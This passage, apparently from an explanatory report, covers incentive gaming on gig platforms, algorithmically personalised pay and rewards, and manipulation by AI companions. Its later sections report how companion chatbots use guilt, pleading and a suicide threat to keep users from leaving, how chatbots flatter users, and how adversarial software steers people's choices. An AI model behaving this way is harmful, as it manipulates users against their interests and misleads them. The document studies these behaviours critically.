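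*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) explains the drivers' incentives with a game between two drivers. Suppose they compete for an average of 1.5 customers, the normal fare is $20, and the app adds a surcharge that grows with the shortage. If only one driver logs off, the other is sure of a passenger at a higher fare. If both log off, they come back in time to share the customers at the highest fare. The table gives one driver's average earnings, calculated with the paper's formula.

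| Maximum surcharge | Both stay online | Only the other logs off | Only this driver logs off | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $15.00 | $22.00 | $11.00 | $19.50 |
| $21 | $15.00 | $27.00 | $13.50 | $30.75 |
| $36 | $15.00 | $32.00 | $16.00 | $42.00 |

With a $6 maximum, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other does, so a joint log-off is unstable, as it is with any maximum below $12. With $21, each does best by copying the other, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. With $36, each earns more by logging off whatever the other does. Logging off together also becomes less attractive if customers give up when fares rise.

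Uber limited the airport surcharge after the press reports, but a low limit also reduces the reward for drivers who respond to a real shortage.

Schröder and colleagues compared prices at 137 locations worldwide and found similar repeated surges in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. Prices alone can't prove that drivers caused the surges. The evidence is stronger for the airport, where reporters spoke to drivers and the evening surges didn't follow the number of seats on arriving planes. Other research also found co-ordinated log-offs, according to Warwick Business School's *Uber drivers found to be fighting back against their algorithmic management*. PBS quotes a message from a drivers' forum: "Guys stay logged off until surge." Another driver warned that Uber would find out.

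### Hiding mistakes and refusing hard cases

People who face a penalty have a reason to keep the offence out of the records. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of fish vendors in Chile who learned from stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish how the checks worked and how to get around them. People also hide things to get rewards. After a census in Indonesia asked about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poor enough for aid.

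Refusing difficult cases is harder to detect, because no offence takes place. In the 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the number of deaths after heart surgery for each hospital and surgeon. The economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that providers began to select their patients, and that results for the sickest got worse. A courier who turns down orders from slow kitchens does the same on a smaller scale. If the app also penalises refusals, workers look for ways to refuse that it doesn't recognise. PBS reports that some Uber drivers who disliked shared rides accepted the first passenger and then logged off, so that the app couldn't send them a second.

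Penalties that allow excuses can be gamed. Meituan gives riders extra time when a kitchen is slow, which protects honest riders from being punished for delays they didn't cause but gives others a reason to report delays that never happened. If a platform accepts every excuse, it effectively has no penalty.

### A fresh start under a new name

Someone with a bad record can escape it by opening a new account if accounts are free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and told members an invented story. When they found out, she moved to other groups and told new stories.

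In one model, players meet a random partner in each round. If both co-operate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a co-operative partner gets 2 and the partner loses 1, and if both cheat they get nothing. Everyone can look up what a partner has done under the partner's current name. If names are permanent, other players can punish a cheat in the next round, and nearly everyone stays honest. If names are free, a cheat can take a new one and pass for a newcomer.

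The players can still deter cheating if they treat newcomers badly enough. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and new ones replace them. In a large group, established players then have to cheat newcomers in about 59 percent of their meetings. This leaves a newcomer 1.11 points worse off, on average, than a player with a good record. A player who cheats gains an extra point now but has a 90 percent chance of staying and losing 1.11 points later. The expected loss is also 1 point, so the player no longer gains by cheating.

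The group loses about 5 percent of the points that full co-operation would bring. Newcomers bear this loss, even though most have done nothing wrong, and they recover only part of it by cheating later newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better when the group is large and people occasionally make mistakes.

Real newcomers face other disadvantages. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

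A platform could charge for new accounts instead, but a fee large enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person a single pseudonym for each community and uses encryption so that even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Delivery apps that check identity documents already give couriers something close to a permanent name, unless a banned courier can borrow someone else's account.

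Free accounts also undermine rewards, since one person can collect a welcome bonus many times. However, people with a good record have a reason to keep the same account. After a mix-up, one eBay seller sent a buyer a cheque for more than the item's price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The seller's reputation discouraged cheating, but it also gave the seller a reason to pay to avoid criticism.

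### A score that allows for gaming

Björkegren and colleagues looked for a scoring rule that would still work if everyone knew it. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. Such scores usually give the most weight to the habits that best predict repayment. Björkegren and colleagues also account for how hard each habit is to fake.

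In one study's model, people change a habit by an amount equal to the reward per unit divided by a measure of how hard the habit is to fake. To estimate that difficulty, the researchers built a phone app and paid people to change one habit at a time, for example 3 shillings for every text they sent that week. By these estimates, changing the number of texts sent was about 17 times easier than changing the number of calls made.

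High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for guessing income paid 0.395 cents for each text not sent. Dividing that payment by an estimated cost of 0.035, the model predicts that people would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The researchers' rule cut the payment to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted drop to about 3 texts. It kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

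If everyone faked by the same amount, people would waste effort but the ranking would stay the same. Gaming damages the ranking because some people are better at it than others. In Kenya, a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as a person at the 10th.

The field experiment had 1,557 participants. In its last stage, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings a week for using their phones in ways that made them look like, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied which rule applied and whether participants could see it. The table shows the average prediction error for income, intelligence and phone activity together.

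| Rule | Secret | Revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Allowing for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The researchers' rule, when revealed, had an error 8 percent higher than that of the secret standard rule, so switching from secrecy to openness in this setting would raise a designer's error by at most 8 percent. The researchers' rule could still be gamed, since revealing it raised its error by 13 percent.

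The errors were also large compared with the average payment of about $3. Phone habits explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income, so the experiment is better evidence about gaming than about how well the app could recognise high earners. The method also requires an experiment to measure the costs, though a survey might be a cheaper way to estimate them. Estimates from 177 people, including academics and online workers, correlated fairly well (0.75) with the measured costs.

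### What the usual defences do to honest people

Keeping a rule secret reduces gaming, but it also leaves people who want to comply without knowing how. In Kenya, participants who knew only that they should act like a high earner made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these estimates are imprecise. A lender may accept this because it wants to predict who will repay, but a secret rule is of little use in a scheme meant to change behaviour, because people can't follow it. Secrecy also fails suddenly when the rule leaks, which gives an advantage to those who hear about it first.

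Companies often keep the rule secret and update it regularly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case, chosen to show how this can fail, in which a company needed more than a thousand updates to come close to the accuracy that the researchers' own rule had from the start. When the company used only the latest data, its rule swung back and forth without settling.

A scheme can use random checks and still make its rules public. For example, a platform can publish its definition of a proper delivery and inspect one in ten at random. But the fewer deliveries it inspects, the larger the fine has to be to deter cheating, and the more an honest courier loses when an inspector makes a mistake. If the platform randomises the rule itself, people can't know what it will judge them on.

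Adding measures helps if they cover a neglected task or are hard to fake. In Kenya, people found it harder to change how much the length of their calls varied than to change the average length. But a courier would also find it harder to understand a score based on variation, so a complicated measure may work partly by confusing people. More measures can make matters worse when corrupt officials apply them, because outsiders find it harder to verify who qualifies.

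Human reviewers can take account of work the software doesn't measure, but they may have favourites. In the Indian carpet firms, output rose by 6 percent when managers chose the winners, and the winners tended to be productive workers with good attendance. Workers also became more likely to think that a personal relationship with the manager helped, and they talked to each other about work 39 percent less often. Genicot and colleagues found that checking on supervisors reduced their favouritism and made them judge merit better when they awarded bonuses. Employers who use human review don't have to hide the rule from workers, but someone has to watch the reviewers.

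## What changes when a learning system sets the incentive?

In most of the schemes described so far, somebody wrote one rule for everyone or for a few tiers. A learning system instead tries several schemes, records how people respond, and picks one for each person.

### How software finds out what works on whom

The method has five steps.

1. Describe each person with the available data, such as age, working hours or past ratings.
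2. Offer each person a randomly chosen scheme, and offer some people none.
3. Record what everyone does.
4. For each scheme, predict what a person with certain characteristics would do with it and without it. The difference is the scheme's estimated effect on that kind of person.
5. Give each person the scheme with the largest estimated effect, but keep choosing randomly for a few people so that the estimates stay up to date.

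Suppose a delivery platform tests a bonus for punctuality and a warning that further lateness will lead to suspension. The table shows the average number of punctual orders per day.

| Couriers | Neither | Bonus | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time, with another job | 15 | 20 | 13 |
| Full-time, with no other income | 32 | 33 | 37 |

With the bonus, a part-timer delivers 5 more orders on time and a full-timer delivers 1 more. With the warning, a full-timer delivers 5 more, but a part-timer delivers 2 fewer because some part-timers log off when warned. If the two groups are the same size, a bonus for everyone adds an average of 3 orders and a warning for everyone adds 1.5. The system adds an average of 5 by sending the next part-timer a bonus and the next full-timer a warning.

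The platform never sees the same courier on the same day with and without a warning, so it has to estimate the warning's effect from similar people. If it has tested only a few people, the scheme with the largest estimated effect may rank first by chance. A fair test of the method therefore has to use new data.

### Twelve thousand people pressing two keys

Opitz, Sliwka and colleagues ran such a test on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs (*The Algorithmic Assignment of Incentive Schemes*, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025). Workers first answered questions about their age, gender, education, personality and preferences, such as how competitive or generous they were. They then had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys in turn as many times as they could, earning one point for each pair.

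In the first experiment, 6,065 workers received either a fixed wage or one of six schemes, chosen at random.

| Scheme | Offer |
|---|---|
| Piece rate | 5 cents per 100 points |
| Bonus | $1 for scoring at least 2,000 points |
| Loss-framed bonus | $1, lost if the score is below 2,000 |
| Gift | $1 regardless, with a request to try for 2,000 |
| Ranking | 2 cents for each percent of earlier participants who did worse |
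| Charity | 3 cents per 100 points, plus 2 cents to Doctors Without Borders |

All six produced more points than the fixed wage. The loss-framed bonus produced the most, though its lead over the ordinary bonus was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict each scheme's effect from the workers' answers. It did best in their checks when choosing from only three schemes: the loss-framed bonus, the ranking and the charity payment.

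In the second experiment, 3,088 workers received the loss-framed bonus, 3,060 received whichever of the three schemes the model predicted would work best, and 230 received the fixed wage. The model assigned 48 percent of its group to the ranking, 39 percent to the loss-framed bonus and 13 percent to the charity payment. The loss-framed bonus raised output by 23.9 percent over the fixed wage, and the model's assignments raised it by 29.3 percent. Someone who already uses the best single scheme would therefore get a little over 4 percent more output by personalising it.

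Roughly three quarters of that gain came from people who had also taken part in the first experiment, whose answers and scores had helped to train the model. They produced about 10 percent more with the model's choice than with the loss-framed bonus. Among newcomers the difference was 1.6 percent, which could easily be chance.

Opitz and colleagues looked for the reason among the newcomers and found that those who answered the survey most consistently and resembled returning workers gained about 14 percent. The model apparently fails when people fill in the survey carelessly. The 14 percent is less certain than the main result because this analysis divides the newcomers into small groups after the fact. But if it is right, a platform that has recorded a courier's behaviour for two years could personalise better than the researchers could with a short questionnaire.

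The model's choices often differed from what a psychologist would have predicted. The survey's measure of loss aversion did so little to predict who would respond to the loss-framed bonus that the researchers dropped it. The model was less likely to assign the ranking to people who called themselves competitive. A learning system can use a pattern that nobody has explained, and people may not be able to find out why they received a particular scheme.

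The model's choices raised women's pay less than men's, because men earned more under the ranking. The researchers had set the model to maximise output, and they point out that a designer could add equal pay as a condition.

### Why the target decides between rewards and penalties

None of the six schemes was a real penalty, since nobody could earn less than the guaranteed payment. The experiment therefore can't show what a learning system would do if it could also fine or suspend people. But the method compares schemes only by their predicted effect on the target, which suggests it would rate a bonus and a threat equally if each were predicted to add five punctual orders.

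Adding costs to the target tends to favour threats. Suppose that for some couriers the bonus adds six punctual orders and the warning adds five. Each extra punctual order is worth 2 yuan to the platform, the bonus costs 6 yuan in total, and the warning costs nothing. A system that maximises punctual orders picks the bonus, but one that maximises profit picks the warning, which earns 10 yuan compared with 6 yuan for the bonus. Law and economics predicts this difference because a promised reward has to be paid when it works, whereas a threatened penalty doesn't have to be carried out.

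The same switch has occurred in a simulation. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-designed rules, describes software that learned to influence players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The software could reward or penalise the players by giving up some of its own payoff. It began by rewarding co-operation. As more players co-operated and the rewards took up more of its payoff, it changed to penalising those who cheated. The players were also programs, so the result shows what the method can lead to, not how people would respond.

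A system can learn who responds to a threat without any data on why they respond. In the courier example, full-timers respond to the warning because they have no other income. The records contain only their deliveries, but the platform ends up threatening the people who depend most on the job.

The system can also overestimate the effect of threats if it ignores people who leave. Suppose the platform warns 100 part-timers, the less active half quit, and the rest deliver 26 punctual orders each. That averages 13 per courier warned, as in the table. But a system that counts only the couriers who stay would record 26, compared with 20 for the bonus, and would start sending warnings to part-timers too.

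A designer can prevent this by counting people who quit as zero, by treating workers' lost income as a cost, or by removing penalties from the options. Someone has to make these decisions about the target and the options before the system starts learning.

### Personalised pay on ride-hailing apps

The method can easily be extended to learn the lowest pay each person will accept. A company that has seen a driver accept many low-paid trips can offer that driver less than it offers others and keep the difference. This tailors pay to the individual, much as the platform tailored its rewards to couriers on flat and hilly routes.

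The legal scholar Veena Dubal argued in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that ride-hailing companies already pay drivers different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using detailed data and formulas that change constantly. She drew on years of research among drivers in California, who found their pay unpredictable and compared the work to gambling. She proposed banning the practice and not allowing workers to waive the ban.

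Uber rejected her account, saying that it does not personalise fares for individual drivers or use a driver's acceptance rate, earnings or past trips to calculate them.

In the largest outside audit, Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with UK drivers who used their data protection rights to obtain their records from Uber. The researchers analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, from before and after Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023. After the change, drivers earned less per hour and waited longer for jobs, while Uber kept a larger share of the fare. Pay became less predictable and differed more between drivers. Uber replied that it did not recognise the figures and that its UK drivers are guaranteed at least the national living wage.

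The audit is good evidence that these drivers did worse, though drivers who volunteer their records may be more dissatisfied than others. It is weaker evidence of personalisation, because prices that follow demand minute by minute would also make pay less predictable and widen the gap between drivers who know when to work and those who don't. Drivers sitting side by side have filmed their phones showing different offers, but the app may have made those offers seconds apart or at random as part of a test.

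Settling the question would require comparing the offers made for the same trip, at the same moment, to drivers with different histories. Only the companies have the records needed to do this. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and its rival Ola to tell a group of drivers more about their automated decisions, including the "earnings profiles" that Ola kept on them.

Personalised bonuses are easier to document than personalised fares. The Thai food-delivery platform, for example, set higher targets for its more active riders. A less active rider could therefore earn a bonus for completing a number of orders that would earn a more active rider only ordinary pay.

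### An AI manager that paid 40 percent less

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to lower pay by working less or quitting when software sets the pay. They hired 382 players of the computer game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in the game, which involves finding materials and crafting them in the right order. After each of three ten-minute rounds, a manager rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid 0, 20 or 50 cents.

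The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a skilled human player, and the second was a human player who received a recommendation from software. The third was an AI program that applied human-written rules based on how quickly the worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The fourth was a program trained on crowdworkers' ratings of videos of the game.

| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated intermediate | Rated advanced | Average pay per round |
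|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI with written rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on videos | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 percent less than the human managers, mainly because it hardly ever rated anyone as advanced, though nobody had programmed it to save money. Its workers still found their treatment as fair, on average, as workers with a human manager did, and they showed no clear drop in motivation.

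Dong and colleagues attribute this to how people took a disappointing rating. Workers had first rated their own skill on the same three levels. They considered a human manager's rating unfair when it was lower than their own and fair when it was higher. With the rule-based AI, their sense of fairness depended much less on the rating. The researchers think people see software as objective and without intentions, so they are less likely to take a low rating as disrespect. In support, they point out that workers judged human managers who received the AI's advice much as they judged other human managers.

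The AI trained on videos paid workers about 60 percent less, and they found it less fair and lost some motivation. This could be because the cut was larger or because the ratings made less sense to them.

The difference between the two AI managers is uncertain. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 with the rule-based AI and 0.14 with the other, on the same scale. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the estimates are close enough that both managers may have reduced motivation a little.

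"Cut" could also mislead, because each worker had the same manager throughout and no one's pay fell. Workers didn't know what the other groups earned. Including the $7.80 everyone received for taking part, a worker with a human manager earned about $8.67 over three rounds, and a worker with the rule-based AI earned about $8.34, which is 4 percent less. A courier whose weekly income fell by 40 percent would notice and could compare pay with colleagues, which the workers in the experiment could not.

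The experiment is still a warning about systems that learn from people's reactions. If workers complain less about a low rating when it comes from software, lower ratings will save money and seem to have no drawback in a system whose target includes wages.

### Steering choices by timing rewards

A learning system can also steer people without changing the total reward it offers. The best-known demonstration is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), in which people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. Each choice produced either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Software tried to make people prefer one of the squares by deciding before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole session.

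The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played the game before. They then trained a second network, the adversary, over thousands of games against the imitation. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, those people chose the target square 70 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards.

The adversary usually began by placing several rewards on the target square. Once a person had settled on that square, the adversary placed the other square's rewards at moments when the person was unlikely to choose it, and few people found them. If someone tried the other square, the adversary briefly increased the rewards on the target square.

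The same method can also be trained towards a fairer goal. In another game, people could invest money with the software, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, returned a lot in the early rounds to gain people's trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round. A version trained to make both sides earn the same returned more, and people invested more over time.

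People could win a few dollars at most, and Dezfouli called the work theoretical in a press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency that employed him. A later competition showed that steering people in this way doesn't require a trained network. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes their winning entry, a hand-written rule for much the same task. As long as people kept choosing the target option, its rewards arrived in a regular pattern they could follow. If they tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time.

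People who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the others found 24.6, so they earned less. Everyone was trying to earn as much as possible, so a schedule that lowered earnings by exploiting people's liking for patterns fits the definition of manipulation used here. A courier's app could work in the same way by placing a good order just after a few bad ones, when the courier is about to log off.

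### A payout rule that people voted for

Designers can also give the system a target that the people affected have chosen. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to win votes. They used a four-player game with a shared fund, similar to one researchers use to study co-operation. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received between 2 and 10. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a payout rule then divided it.

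Each simple rule for sharing out the fund had a weakness. Equal shares, the usual rule in this game, encouraged people to keep their coins. Paying people in proportion to the coins they put in preserved the gap between rich and poor. A third rule paid people in proportion to the share of their own coins that they gave. Suppose a player with 10 coins gives 5, and three players with 2 coins each give everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, but the rich player gets back only about 2.5, while the others get about 5 each. Rich players therefore had little reason to give, which kept the fund smaller.

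The researchers trained networks to imitate human players, including how they voted, and then trained the AI to design a rule that would win those votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for further paid rounds.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 60.8% |
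| In proportion to the share of one's own coins given | 54.5% |
| Payouts chosen by trained human referees | 62.4% |
| Rule from an AI trained on purely selfish simulated players | 57.2% |

The AI's rule resembled its closest rival, the third in the table, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. A player who put in 4 of 10 coins might get almost nothing back and end up with about 6, while a player who gave nothing got nothing from the fund but kept all 10. The rule therefore penalised low contributions compared with giving nothing, and a majority voted for it.

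The system lost its lead over its closest rival when wealth was most unequal, winning 47.4 percent of the votes. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win a majority may neglect minorities, and they present the work as a research method, not as a way to govern.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, training an AI to share out a common resource among people who could either return some of it with interest or keep the proceeds. The AI encouraged people to keep contributing. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another project that started from a random payout rule and improved it through about seven rounds of human votes, until it beat strong rules designed by people. They still consider the field to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

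### People who teach the system to pay them

People who know a system learns from them can change what it learns. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants may try to sway the final rule if they know their behaviour will train it. Opitz and colleagues add that workers might give false answers to get the scheme they prefer, and suggest using only data that is hard to fake.

In the courier example, a full-timer who wants bonuses instead of warnings could ignore the warnings for a few weeks and hurry only when the app offers a bonus. The system would then estimate that the courier responds to bonuses. But the courier loses something by ignoring a warning, and the system estimates effects from many people at once, so one person's protest hardly changes the estimate. The plan works better if a few hundred full-timers act together, as the drivers at the airport near Washington did when they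 logged off to raise the fare.

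## How do chatbots and AI companions reward and penalise their users?

A chatbot can reward or penalise its users with words alone. If a user describes an argument with a friend, a reply that takes the user's side is pleasant, while a cold or disappointed reply is unpleasant. Such replies can influence what people type and how long they stay. This matters most for AI companions, which are apps that simulate a friend, partner or mentor and earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases.

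A company that rewards users with praise or affection can promise as much as it likes, because words cost it almost nothing. Users therefore lack the protection that workers can have when rewards cost the company money.

### Affection, jealousy and guilt

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman said she turned to her companion more often because it would always agree that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. Another came to trust hers more after it described her habit of giving up as a clever way to protect herself.

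Some replies worked as penalties. One participant received jealous messages after mentioning that she had a boyfriend. She started calling him "my boy best friend" instead, and the replies became a little friendlier. Another participant wanted to end the relationship because of her companion's possessive messages, and the app replied with a threat of suicide. A user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the company may not have planned the threat. The threat left her afraid to try another companion.

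Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so the interviews can't show how common such messages are. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues tested five popular companion apps with a fixed script. When the tester wrote that they were going to cancel and delete the app, most of the apps replied with sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!"

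The apps combine such messages with ordinary gamification. Replika, Linky and Paradot give the relationship a level that rises as the user does certain things, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". All three also give users virtual coins for opening the app each day. In Replika, the companion's animated figure reacts happily when the user spends money on it.

None of this proves that companions are especially habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People who choose a companion because they are lonely may respond differently from people assigned one by researchers.

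### What happens when a user says goodbye

A company that earns money from the use of its app has a reason to keep people from leaving, and many users say goodbye before they go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found a farewell in 23 percent of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and in about 12 percent of conversations in two other datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

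The researchers then tested how six companion apps reply to a goodbye. An AI model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app.

In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies, or 37 percent, used emotional pressure or a lure to keep the user in the conversation. An earlier version of the paper gave the figure as 43 percent. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 27 for Character.ai and 14 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support users' wellbeing, produced no such replies. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, because PolyBuzz and Chai, which had the highest and lowest rates of the five, both showed ads.

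De Freitas and colleagues sorted the chatbots' replies to goodbyes into six tactics. By the definitions used here, only one promises a reward, by hinting that something interesting is still to come. Four make leaving unpleasant, so they work as penalties, although "You're leaving already?" is a very mild one. In the sixth, the chatbot ignores the goodbye.

In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and each person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange with an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

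| Reply to the goodbye | Type | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | Neither | | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | Reward | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | Penalty | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | Penalty | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
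| "You're leaving already?" | Mild penalty | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Penalty | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Neither | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used several tactics. All five tested tactics kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The promise of one more thing had the largest effect and produced the paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times in engagement after the goodbye. In absolute terms, people sent three to four extra messages and stayed 82 seconds longer. The researchers had told them when to say goodbye, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually need to leave.

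People stayed out of curiosity when the reply promised something more. The penalties made some of them angry, and angry people wrote more, for example to tell the chatbot it was being creepy, but did not stay much longer. Guilt had no measurable effect, although several messages seemed designed to cause it. However, their conversations had lasted only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may feel guiltier.

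In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those promised one more thing expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received an ordinary farewell, so enjoyment doesn't explain why they stayed. The promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. It is manipulation by the definition used here, because it keeps people in a conversation by exploiting their curiosity.

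Politeness also kept people talking. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had written at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 75 percent of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent answered politely. One person wrote, "You take care of yourself too."

Compared with an ordinary farewell, grabbing the user's arm raised people's intention to quit the app by 28 points, and begging the user to stay raised it by 24. Both penalties also made people more willing to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally responsible. The promised reward of one more thing had no measurable effect on any of these, though people rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. People were answering questions about an imaginary app, so the results don't show how many real users would leave.

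The apps used the promise in only 16 percent of their manipulative replies, less than half as often as the mild reproach. A company that cared only about use would choose the promise every time, so effectiveness apparently didn't determine which reply the apps gave. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, from training or from the fictional characters the models were imitating.

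Suspecting manipulation may help users resist it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for a Harvard webinar, reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay if they suspect manipulation. But De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this tactic.

### Agreement as a reward

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy. It rewards users for telling the chatbot their opinions.

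Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49 percent more often than people. This seems to be the average gap, in percentage points, on three sets of questions:

- On ordinary requests for advice, the gap was 48. People endorsed the action in 39 percent of cases, which would put the models at about 87 percent.
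- On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.
- On descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47 percent of cases.

The percentages count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave such a reply to about 900 of the 3,027 ordinary requests for advice.

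In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues tested how this agreement affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

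The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and had larger effects, partly because people who didn't get an agreeing reply were told they were wrong. Neither a friendly, human-like style nor being told that the reply came from an AI instead of a human changed how people judged the conflict. The experiments measured what people said they would do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

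*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several points of view, which separates the effect of agreement from that of criticism. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, although the two teams asked different questions.

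Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. The sycophantic chatbot consistently made people feel more understood, and its users became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, while users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs at 5.70. They still spent as much time with other people as before. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it appeared after about ten conversations, and some people talk to chatbots every day.

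When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

More flattery doesn't always bring more trust or longer conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective version and two sycophantic versions. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average scores for satisfaction and trust. The objective one scored lowest on respect and satisfaction (3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one), but people exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57 per discussion) as with the most sycophantic one (3.28).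 No experiment described here followed people for months to see whether they chose to return to a flattering chatbot.

Newer models may flatter less than those that Cheng and colleagues tested. Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, and used the results to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

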